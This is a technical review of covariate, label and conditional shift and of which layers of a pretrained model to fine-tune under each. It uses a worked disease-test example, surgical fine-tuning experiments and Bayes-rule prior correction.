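# Label shift, covariate shift and conditional shift: their effects on pretrained models fine-tuned on small datasets

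## What are covariate, label and conditional shift, and where can each occur?

Pretraining trains a neural network on a large, general dataset before anyone has decided what the network is for. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset that matches a particular use, such as a few hundred labelled scans from one hospital. Ideally, most of what the network learned in pretraining carries over and the small dataset has to supply only what is missing, but this depends on how the two datasets differ. Statisticians treat each dataset as a sample from a probability distribution over inputs and outcomes, and they call a difference between two such distributions a shift. The pretraining data come from the source distribution and the fine-tuning data from the target distribution, which, if all goes well, also describes the cases on which people later use the model.

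In a network of this kind, the layers before the last turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers called features, which make up the representation. The last layer, the head, turns the representation into a prediction, usually a probability for each class. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. Linear probing keeps the representation frozen and trains only the head on the target data, so the result depends heavily on what the representation already contains. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fits linear probes at successive layers of an image network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large set of labelled photographs, both before and after fine-tuning the network on other image sets.

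To tell whether pretraining helped, a researcher needs to compare the fine-tuned model with a from-scratch control, which is the same network trained on the same target examples from random weights. If the pretrained model does worse than the control, the result is usually called negative transfer. If it does better, the sample-efficiency gain is how many times more target data the control would need to match it. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), the networks predict airflow in place of a computationally intensive physical simulation, and fine-tuning uses 1,000 target examples. On one target, full fine-tuning reduced the error in predicted lift to 0.0478, compared with 0.0605 for the control. Updating only the head and some normalisation parameters, 0.05% of the weights, gave 0.0602. The pretrained model's error was therefore about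 a fifth lower than the control's with full fine-tuning but almost the same with the partial update, although this comparison uses a single draw of the data.

### Two ways to write one distribution

Write x for the input and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a certain input together with a certain outcome, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

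The joint distribution of inputs x and classes y can always be written as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y). P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each class given the input, which a classifier tries to estimate. P(y) gives the class proportions, and P(x|y) describes how inputs are distributed within each class. The three shifts differ in which factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

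- **Covariate shift**: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. (A covariate is a statistician's word for an input variable.)
- **Label shift**: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Medical writers speak of prevalence shift.
- **Conditional shift**: P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same. The common alternative name is concept shift.

Both factors of the joint distribution can change at once. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed these cases but set them aside as rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". More recently, Zhang, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching*, cite evidence that real data often violate both the covariate-shift and the label-shift assumption, and they build a method for cases where P(x) and P(y|x) both differ.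 Their method uses a small number of labelled target examples. Fine-tuning also has such examples, which make the mixed case easier to handle than it would be with inputs alone.

The definition of label shift leaves P(x) and P(y|x) unmentioned, and it is easy to assume that they stay fixed. Normally both move. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the argument for P(x) in the two-class case: if the proportions could change without any effect on the mix of inputs, the two classes would have to look exactly alike, and no classifier could learn to separate them. For P(y|x) the reason is Bayes' rule,

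P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

in which P(y) appears on the right. An ambiguous input becomes more likely to belong to a class once that class is more common.

Label shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, however, when the classes do not overlap. Suppose all members of one class fall between 0 and 1 and all members of the other fall between 2 and 3. Changing the class proportions changes how many inputs land in each interval, but the class of every input is still certain. This is both label shift and covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same point about any label that the input fully determines. González and colleagues keep the categories separate by requiring that P(x|y) also change under covariate shift, but this requirement is optional. The effect of label shift on the correct predictions depends on how much the classes overlap. Class proportions matter little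 when classifying clear photographs of cats and dogs, but they matter a lot when interpreting a faint shadow on a lung scan.

### A disease test under each shift

In this example, the input x is a test result, positive or negative, and the outcome y is whether the person has an illness. The test is positive for 90% of people who have the illness and 20% of people who do not, and 10% of the source population is ill. Then 9% of the population is ill and tests positive, and 18% is healthy and tests positive, so 27% tests positive. A person who tests positive therefore has a one-in-three chance of being ill (9 out of 27).

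| | Tests positive | Ill, given a positive | Ill, given a negative | Ill overall | Positive among the ill | Positive among the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 27% | 33% | 1.4% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Label shift | 48% | 75% | 7.7% | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 48% | 33% | 1.4% | 17% | 96% | 38% |
| Conditional shift | 27% | 75% | 1.4% | 21% | 95% | 9% |

An outbreak produces label shift. Prevalence rises to 40%, and although the test works as well as before on both ill and healthy people, a person who tests positive now has a 75% chance of being ill.

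To illustrate covariate shift, suppose a specialist clinic selects patients only by test result and takes in more of those who test positive, until they make up 48% of its patients. This selection doesn't change the probability of disease given a test result, so a patient who tests positive still has a 33% chance of having the disease. Prevalence at the clinic is about 17%.

The conditional shift could come from a health authority that widens its definition of the illness to include mild cases. The same 27% test positive, but 75% of them now count as ill. (The last row of the table also assumes that a negative means what it meant before. The definition does not require that.)

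The outbreak and the specialist clinic have the same input distribution, with 48% of people testing positive and 52% testing negative. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, the best-known being the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and any divergence between the test results in these two places is zero. Yet the right prediction for a positive test is 75% in the outbreak and 33% at the clinic. A model that had learned the source perfectly would predict 33% for every positive and 1.4% for every negative, averaging 17% in both places. That average equals the true rate at the clinic but is less than half the true rate in the outbreak, where the model has lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Under the conditional shift, the input distribution matches the source, so a check on inputs alone would not detect the shift.

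Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a more realistic example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A clinic trains a pneumonia predictor on chest X-rays taken when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the predictor flags 5% of patients. They reason that the true rate is probably even higher, because a classifier trained on a rare disease tends to predict "healthy" in ambiguous cases. This reasoning holds if the disease has only become more common and still looks the same on X-rays. It would fail if the clinic had started selecting patients by how their X-rays looked.

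### What a "change in the outcome" can mean

"A change in outcomes" can refer to at least three events that have little in common. People sometimes say that such a change harms a pretrained model more than a change in inputs does.

Label shift is a change in the class proportions, P(y), while the appearance of each class stays the same, as in the outbreak. Correcting for it later often takes few examples or none. Prevalence also rises at the specialist clinic, from 10% to 17%, but that is covariate shift, so a change in P(y) alone is not enough to identify label shift.

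Another kind of shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which can happen while the overall class proportions stay the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give an example in which half the population is over 40. In the source population, 40% of the older half and 20% of the younger half have a disease, while in the target population the figures are 50% and 10%. The overall rate is 30% in both, so comparing class proportions would not reveal the change, but disease risks estimated from age in the source would be wrong for both age groups in the target. Annotators can cause the same kind of change without any change in the patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe health centres in one international project that follow slightly different grading scales, so the same image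 would receive different labels at different sites.

The remaining event is a label-set change, in which the list of possible outcomes changes. If the target lacks some of the source classes, this can still be ordinary label shift with some proportions at zero. González and colleagues give the example of a digit recogniser trained on 0 to 9 and then given only binary digits. The zeros and ones look the same as before, but the other eight classes are absent. If the target contains a class that the source never had, the label shift calculation fails because it divides the class's new proportion by its old one, which is zero. Lipton and colleagues therefore require every target class to occur in the source. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues write in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) that without prior knowledge there is no proper way to reason about a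 class that the source does not represent.

Studies of label shift exclude new classes, but fine-tuning usually involves them. A network pretrained to name objects in photographs has no output for pneumonia, so practitioners replace its head with one that has random weights and train the new head on the target examples. Much pretraining uses no human labels at all, and the network instead learns to fill in a hidden part of the input or to match two altered copies of one image. Label shift and conditional shift are defined only when y is the same variable in source and target. If y was one of thousands of object classes in pretraining and is the presence or absence of pneumonia in the target, there is no way to say whether P(y) has changed. One can still ask whether the network's features separate the new classes, but that does not concern class proportions.

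Even with a shared outcome, the type of shift can depend on how specific the labels are. González and colleagues mention ecologists who estimate the amounts of various plankton from photographs and group the many species into broad classes. If one species blooms, its class grows and the average appearance of that class changes, because the species now makes up more of it. This would be label shift if each species had its own label, but with the broad classes it isn't, because P(x|y) changes.

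### Where the definitions run out

Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of a change in P(y|x) fails when the source and target distributions have different supports, meaning the sets of inputs they can produce. For an input that the source never produces, any value of P(y|x) is consistent with the source distribution. So if the source is holiday photographs and the target is chest X-rays, calling the difference covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stayed the same, even though the source doesn't define P(y|x) for X-rays.

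Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing inputs. An optimal transport plan matches source inputs with target inputs at the lowest total distance (plus a smoothing term that makes the plan unique). Conditional shift is then the average difference between the outcome distributions of the paired inputs. When the two input distributions coincide and each input has one definite outcome, the unsmoothed version reduces to the ordinary definition. The amount of conditional shift depends on which distance is chosen, since an X-ray and a photograph might be close under one distance and far apart under another. The theory applies to both raw inputs and learned representations, so in practice the distance may come from the pretrained network.

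The type of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that covariate shift may not remain covariate shift after a transformation of the inputs that loses information. In the disease test example, suppose the chance of illness depends on both the test result and the patient's age, that this dependence never changes, and that the target population is older. A model that receives both inputs faces covariate shift. If it receives only the test result, P(y|x) has changed, because a positive result now means a higher chance of illness. A pretrained network's representation is also a transformation that can lose information. If pretraining has taught the network to discard something that matters in the target, covariate shift at the input can become a change in the relation between the label and the features the head receives.

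### Cause and effect as a guide

Often there are no data to determine the type of shift, and the best guide is then an assumption about how the data were generated. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) divides prediction tasks by causal direction. In causal prediction the input causes the outcome, while in anticausal prediction the outcome causes the input. Recognising a handwritten 7 is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image.

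They then assume that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In gene splicing, their example, the cell's machinery may work in much the same way across species whose genomes have quite different statistics. For causal prediction the mechanism is P(y|x), which should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, so we should expect covariate shift. For anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(x|y), and a change in the frequency of the causes is label shift.

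Predicting lung cancer from smoking fits the causal pattern. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke and how much, but should not change the cancer risk of a given smoking habit. Diagnosis instead predicts a cause, the disease, from its effects, the symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues caution that in the causal case, the fitted model may need to change even if P(y|x) is stable, because a model trained on finite data may fit well where source inputs are common but badly where target inputs are common.

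Castro and colleagues suggest checking a task's causal direction by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. In their skin-lesion example, the same images can support both kinds of task. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change it. The disease caused the appearance, so the task is anticausal, and the likely changes are in prevalence or in how the disease shows itself. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from looking at the skin, editing could have changed it, so the task is causal, and the likely changes are in the patient population or in annotation habits. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as on the image.

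How the data were collected can matter as much as the causal direction. Choosing cases by their images tends to produce covariate shift, as at the specialist clinic, while choosing them by outcome produces label shift. Castro and colleagues point out that practitioners cause label shift themselves whenever they rebalance the classes for training.

A change of scanner is hard to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats differences between scanners as covariate shift, and expects pretrained representations to remain useful there when the domains share low-level structure. Castro and colleagues put scanner changes in a separate category, acquisition shift, which can accompany either causal direction. The separate category seems safer because a new scanner can change P(y|x) as well as the images. For example, a blurrier scanner might make a tumour and a harmless cyst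 appear as the same grey patch, so that patch would no longer indicate the same diagnosis as before.

### How the names came apart

Researchers studied these problems before the current names existed. Lipton and colleagues trace methods for label shift to epidemiology in 1966 and to econometrics in 1977, where researchers had to work with samples chosen by outcome. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000. The 2009 collection on dataset shift gave the field its name, and Storkey's chapter sorted the causes of shift into six groups, including covariate shift, prior probability shift (an older name for label shift), biased sample selection and changes in measurement.

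Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms and found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the opposite of the usual meaning. They tied their own definitions to causal direction, so that covariate shift could occur only in causal tasks, where inputs cause outcomes, and prior probability shift only in anticausal tasks, where outcomes cause inputs. Most later authors kept the formulas but dropped that restriction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also defined concept shift as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed for causal tasks, and as a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed for anticausal ones.

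That double definition may be one source of the confusion over "conditional shift". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats the term as a synonym for concept shift, meaning a change in P(y|x). Castro and colleagues apply it to a change in how a disease manifests in the body, which is a change in P(x|y). Teisseyre and Mielniczuk have introduced "conditional probability shift" for a change in the class probabilities given some of the features, while the distribution of the other features, given those features and the class, stays fixed. Label shift also has several names, and González and colleagues list prior shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift, among others. Because the terms vary this much, it is safer to identify the shift in any of these papers by its formula than by its name.

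### Two places for a shift

Storkey distinguished dataset shift, which usually concerns two closely related environments, from transfer learning, which uses information from a variety of earlier environments in a new one. Both can apply to a pretrained model that is fine-tuned and then deployed. The pretraining data differ from the fine-tuning data, which may in turn differ from the deployment data.

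Practitioners have labelled examples, if only a few dozen, to correct for a shift between pretraining and fine-tuning, but they typically have none for a shift between fine-tuning and deployment. Much of the literature on covariate and label shift developed around this harder case. Fine-tuning can even create the second shift while correcting the first. Suppose a hospital takes a model pretrained on a population where 10% of people were ill, fine-tunes it on records from the outbreak, and keeps using it after prevalence has fallen back to 10%. The fine-tuned model will now give a 75% chance of illness for a positive result when the true chance is again 33%, so the hospital would have been better off using the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

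Published experiments usually test either the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning data or the gap between fine-tuning and test data. The airflow study varies the first gap, so it bears directly on when pretraining helps. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) examines the second by measuring the calibration of trained image classifiers on shifted test sets. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated on these sets than classifiers trained from scratch, and a further comparison traced the advantage to pretraining rather than to the models' larger size. This is good evidence that pretraining helps a model withstand a shift that comes after fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't measure how much a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning data harms performance, because it compares pretrained models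 with models trained from scratch, and only under shifts that come after training.

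## Which layers of a pretrained model does each shift make wrong?

A shift can leave most of a network's layers working as well on the target data as they did on the source data. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces darker images, the layers that detect edges may need adjusting, while the layers that use edges to recognize organs and organs to make a diagnosis could stay as they are. Fine-tuning only the layers that are wrong then makes better use of a few hundred target examples, because there are fewer weights to fit and the other layers keep what they learned from far more source data.

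Practitioners have usually tuned the last layer or the last few, assuming that early features still work on the new data. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, showed that tuning earlier layers can work better. They tuned one block of neighbouring layers at a time, froze the rest, and found that the best block to tune depended on the shift.

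### A network with two layers

Their analysis starts with a network small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

Here B holds the first-layer weights, v is the head, and φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose pretraining has found B and v that give no error on the source.

Some shifts distort the inputs, replacing x with Ax for some invertible matrix A, but leave the outcomes unchanged. Changes in brightness and Gaussian blur have this form. Retraining the first layer can remove the resulting error completely by changing its weights from B to BA⁻¹, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining only the head may not help at all. For example, if A = −I, every input changes sign. If the entries of Bx were all positive on the source, they are all negative on the target, and ReLU turns them into zeros. The head then receives the same input for every example, so it cannot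 predict different outcomes.

If instead the inputs stay the same and every outcome y becomes ty, for some constant t, replacing the head v with tv gives the right answer everywhere. Retraining the first layer while keeping v may fail. For example, if t = −1 and all the weights in v are positive, the model can't produce the negative outcomes that the target requires, because ReLU never outputs negative numbers.

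Changing the outcome from y to ty is a conditional shift that is easy to correct with a new head, because the new outcome is a simple function of the old one. If the new outcome depended on information irrelevant to the old one, pretraining might have discarded that information, in which case a new head would not be enough.

Input distortion is harder to classify. Where distorted and original inputs overlap, the same x can have one outcome in the source and another in the target, so P(y|x) has changed too. Distortion is compatible with covariate shift if the distorted inputs are unlike any in the source. Badly blurred photographs nearly meet this condition, because the source contains hardly any of them and blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

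### Why tuning every layer can do worse

Full fine-tuning can do worse than tuning only the wrong layer, even though it can change that layer too. Lee and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 for a true covariate shift and a linear network whose representation is a single number. Source inputs vary in d_src directions. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half vary in d_orth new directions at right angles to the old ones.

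Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning examples. If there are fewer than d_src examples, some source directions never occur, and the first layer keeps its pretrained behaviour along them. With the head frozen, predictions along those directions stay correct while the first layer learns the new directions. The target error reaches zero with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds 10 d_orth ln(2/δ).

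Full fine-tuning also changes the head, which is a single number v in this network. Changing v rescales the predictions in every direction, which makes them wrong in source directions that no fine-tuning example covered. Those predictions stay correct only if v ends at its starting value. Training both layers together keeps v² − |b|² constant, where b is the vector of first-layer weights, so b would also have to end at its original length. Along the new directions, that length comes from the random weights the network had before pretraining. The chance that it equals the length needed to fit the target is zero, so full fine-tuning always leaves some error.

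With 1,000 source directions, 5 new ones and δ = 0.1, the theorem covers samples of 150 to 999 examples. It doesn't give the size of the remaining error, which could be negligible. Real networks also have much wider representations. Still, this mechanism plausibly leads full fine-tuning to distort useful features when there are few examples.

### Experiments on image classifiers

For CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues trained a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 images with one type of severe damage, such as blur, frost or noise, and averaged the results over 14 types. For CIFAR-Flip, they kept the photographs intact and changed each class number from y to 9 − y, so that class 0 swapped with class 9, for example.

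The table shows accuracy on the target for these and five other datasets. Lee and colleagues selected the best block with held-out target data.

| Dataset | What changes | Best part to tune | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Images are damaged | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Images are damaged | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
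| Living-17 | New subtypes of each animal class | Middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of each object class | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Class numbers are permuted | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer indicates bird type | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Gender no longer indicates hair colour | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

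Fine-tuning itself produced most of the improvement. Choosing the right block added between 0.4 points (Living-17, within the error) and 7.9 points (CIFAR-Flip). The source and target always had the same classes, so these experiments don't cover the common case in which a pretrained network needs a new head for new classes.

Lee and colleagues call CIFAR-Flip a label shift, but in this report's terms it is a conditional shift. The photographs stay the same and the ten classes remain equally common, but the correct label for every photograph changes. Because every class gets a new number, all of the pretrained model's previously correct predictions become wrong. Almost everything it learned is still useful, though, and reordering its ten outputs would restore its original accuracy. The result is therefore evidence about relabelling, not about changes in class proportions.

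Waterbirds and CelebA also count as "output-level" shifts in their scheme, although no photograph changes its label. In the Waterbirds source, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, while the target has equal numbers of all four combinations. As far as the image determines the bird, this is covariate shift. Tuning the last layer on 400 images still worked best, presumably because the representation already described both the bird and the background, and the head relied too much on the background. So the type of shift alone doesn't determine which layer to tune. It also matters what the network learned from the source. (The starting accuracies for these two-class tasks are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably refer to the group on which the model does worst.)

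Two less artificial datasets fit the same account. Lee and colleagues used CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, for both. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose lighting and processing differ between hospitals. Tuning only the embedding layer, the first in the network, gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning and 86.2% without any fine-tuning. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use from different regions and years. Tuning the last three layers worked best there, giving 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning and 35.5% without any. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shape and spacing of buildings change between regions, and that later layers represent such features.

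They relate the pattern to the assumption of independent mechanisms that Schölkopf and colleagues use. Under this assumption, if one step in generating the data changes, only the part of the network that reverses that step should need tuning. To test the idea more directly, they added noise to the weights of one part of a trained network and then tried to repair the network by fine-tuning. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block gave 92.5% accuracy, tuning everything gave 87.8%, and tuning only the last layer gave 33.7%. When the noise was elsewhere, full fine-tuning came within a point of the best result. Tuning only the wrong layer can therefore reduce accuracy much more than tuning too many layers.

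On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of tuning the first block appeared with as little as one image per class and shrank as the target data grew. We would expect this if the harm comes from directions that the examples don't cover. The differences were also smaller with another optimiser, AdamW, so some of the benefit in the table may come from the training settings.

The choice of which layers to update can matter far more when a model is adapted without labels. Lee and colleagues also adapted models to a stream of damaged ImageNet images by making the predictions for altered copies of each image more confident and consistent. Updating every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

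Label shift in the strict sense is missing from these experiments. When P(x|y) is unchanged, the features separate the classes as well as before, so the correction belongs in the output probabilities. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes such a case, a test stream in which the mix of classes varies over time. The adaptation methods stayed fairly stable but did not take advantage of the class proportions. On damaged images, the best methods adjusted normalisation layers, which rescale features throughout the network. Those methods were less competitive on natural and fine-grained shifts.

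### Later and larger models

The accuracies from 2022 come from vision models that are small by current standards. Later experiments support the general pattern, but they don't show that a given shift always affects the same layers. *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) generates new weights for an image classifier to suit each target distribution. The weights changed most in the bottom layers for corrupted images, in the middle layers for feature-level shifts and in the high layers when the categories shifted. But *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) found that the middle layers of a ResNet-50 were the most sensitive to a change of domain, and that the pattern varied with the architecture and the dataset.

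In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one region of each model at a time on 20 demonstrations per task and measured how much its weights changed relative to their original size. Changes in lighting and colour changed the vision encoder's weights most, while reworded instructions changed those of the language layers most. Unfamiliar objects affected both the vision encoder and the action head, which outputs the robot's movements, probably because a new shape needs a new grip. The most affected region for each shift was the same in all five models.

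Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning and changing the lighting are both covariate shifts, but they call for changes in different parts of the model. In a model with several kinds of input, the label "covariate shift" is therefore too broad to identify which layers need tuning. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the distance a region moves is an imperfect measure, because a region can move a long way to compensate for errors that arise elsewhere. However, they found that this distance correlated well with how much success on the task the region recovered.

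In the airflow experiments in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, the target contained a new family of wing shapes with the same physics. Tuning only the normalisation parameters and the head again gave no advantage over training from scratch (errors in lift of 0.0566 and 0.0537, respectively). Tuning the decoder, the output half of the network, reduced the error to 0.0399, close to the 0.0387 from full fine-tuning. Tuning later layers therefore gave most of the benefit of full fine-tuning, even though the shift was in the inputs. No experiment tuned the input half alone, which might have worked as well or better.

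An adapter, a small trainable module, scored 0.0412 on the same task when added to the frozen pretrained network and 0.1117 when added to a frozen network with random weights (lower is better). The pretrained features were therefore useful for the new wings, but the network had to combine them differently, which took more than a new head.

### Label noise in language models

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), the fine-tuning data for three language models contained wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical errors, and the test data were clean. In the sentiment task, a wrong label meant marking a positive review as negative or the reverse. If a review has probability p of being positive and a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the probability of a positive label becomes

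(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If 40% of labels are flipped, a clearly positive review has a positive label only 60% of the time. If the two classes were equally common before the flipping, they still are. Label noise therefore changes P(y|x) but not necessarily the class proportions, so its effects are not evidence about label shift.

At this noise level, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2, from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2, and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2. Typing or grammatical errors in 40% of the examples changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the published version, which covers five models and four tasks, Li and Sen also conclude that label noise is generally the most harmful of the three.

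The comparison is uneven, though, because the typing errors affected about a tenth of the words in a text, which usually leaves it readable, while a flipped label is completely wrong. If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the correct label is also still the more likely one for a clear review, so a model with enough data could learn to ignore the flips. Accuracy falls because the model fits the wrong labels in a limited sample.

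Representations in the early layers were very similar whether the model had trained on clean or noisy data. The differences were generally larger in the later layers, which contain more information about the task. This agrees with the CIFAR-Flip result, where the last layer was the right one to tune, but it is weaker evidence because a small difference in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network.

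Other work on language models shows that it is hard to locate a change, because the layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning barely changed the early weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and changed the late ones most. But across the many models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), improvements in accuracy correlated most strongly with weight changes in the middle layers, about 60% of the way through.

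Swapping layers between models gives a more direct test. *Represented but misread* (2026) put the first 8 layers of the original Apertus language model beneath the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and the effect of fine-tuning on the model's judgements disappeared. In the reverse swap, the effect appeared with 16 fine-tuned layers beneath the original upper layers but not with 8, so the first 8 fine-tuned layers were necessary but not sufficient. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing late layers on top of both the original and the fine-tuned early layers, since a change in the late layers may work only when the early layers are fine-tuned too. However, the late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, had a large effect even on top of the original early layers. These swaps compare models before and after fine-tuning and don't vary the type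 of shift, so the 2022 pattern remains largely untested in language models.

### Can the layers be chosen automatically?

Tuning each block in turn and comparing the results on held-out target data is reliable, but it takes one training run per block and uses up labelled examples. Lee and colleagues tried a cheaper criterion, the relative gradient norm:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

Here θ is a layer's weights and g is the gradient of the target loss with respect to them. A large value means that fitting the target examples requires a large change relative to the size of the weights. Auto-RGN rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result.

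Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 81.4%, which gave about half the gain possible from choosing the best block. On CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7%, far below the 93.8% from tuning the last layer. It did not improve on full fine-tuning on Waterbirds or CelebA. Another criterion, based on how consistent the gradients are across examples, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

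In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) tested Auto-RGN without target labels, using the model's own predictions instead. With a ResNet-18, average accuracy was 64.8% with no adaptation, 64.0% with Auto-RGN and 60.8% when every layer adapted. With a larger ResNet-50, Auto-RGN was one point more accurate than no adaptation. The best layer also changed with the loss function, even for the same shift, so the shift alone doesn't determine which layer is best. On shifts they picked because the choice of layer mattered a lot, adapting the best block gave 64.1% accuracy and adapting the worst gave 43.5%. Their own method, which favours layers whose successive updates point in a similar direction, gave 59.4%.

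*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. Pasichnyk had earlier claimed that gradients on misclassified images show which layers to retrain, but in a test of all 35 ways to choose three of a ResNet-18's seven layer groups, the gradient-based choice ranked 11th, no better than chance. Gradients were more useful for avoiding bad choices, since retraining the groups with the smallest gradients did the most harm. This was a small experiment in correcting errors, without any distribution shift, but few other studies compare their choice of layers with every alternative. Developers already use similar criteria for language models. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that measures gradients on five small batches and adds adapters only to the layers with the largest gradients.

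Syed and colleagues score the regions of a robot model by how much a shift affects them, using gradients and a comparison of source and target representations. From ten unlabelled observations, the scores ranked the regions in nearly the same order as actual fine-tuning did (a median rank correlation of 0.91). The researchers then gave each region adapters in proportion to its score. With all their shifts applied at once, this raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 23.4% to 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from full fine-tuning. When several shifts occur together, adapting only one region can be worse than adapting all of them equally. With the same number of trainable parameters, putting them all in the most affected region gave 56.1%, while spreading them evenly gave 62.4%.

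The method also worked on a physical robot arm given reworded instructions, succeeding in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 after full fine-tuning and 7 when a similar number of trainable parameters was spread evenly. But when objects partly hid the target from the camera, the scores did not single out one region. The method then succeeded 16 times, compared with 19 for the best alternative, a difference that could be due to chance.

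## Why can a change in class proportions often be corrected with few examples?

Label shift leaves the representation as useful as before, and the model's probabilities are wrong only because they reflect the old class proportions. Anyone who knows the new proportions can correct the model's outputs exactly with Bayes' rule, without further training.

### One constant per class

Write P_S for probabilities in the source and P_T for probabilities in the target. If we write out Bayes' rule for both and divide one by the other, P(x|y) cancels because it is the same in both, which leaves

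P_T(y|x) / P_S(y|x) = [P_T(y) / P_S(y)] × [P_S(x) / P_T(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can correct the model by multiplying its probability for each class by w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

A classifier's head computes a score for each class, called a logit, then exponentiates and rescales these scores to get probabilities. Multiplying a probability by w(y) is the same as adding log w(y) to the logit, so the correction is one constant per class. *AdaPCLA* (2026), which describes a method for generating artificial health records, proves that, with two classes, the constant is the log-odds of the class in the target minus its log-odds in the source. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for clinical risk scores.

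In the disease test example, 10% of the source population and 40% of the outbreak population are ill, so the odds of illness rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. For a positive test, a model that has learned the source perfectly gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 3, or 75%, the correct probability in the outbreak. For a negative test, the same factor raises the probability from 1.4% to 7.7%. In both cases the correction adds log 6, about 1.79, to the logit.

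If only the decision matters, moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting the probabilities. A doctor who treats everyone with a corrected probability above 50% treats the same patients as one who uses the uncorrected model with a threshold of 1/7, or about 14%. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Menon and colleagues with the general result that thresholds moved this way give the best possible classifier under label shift.

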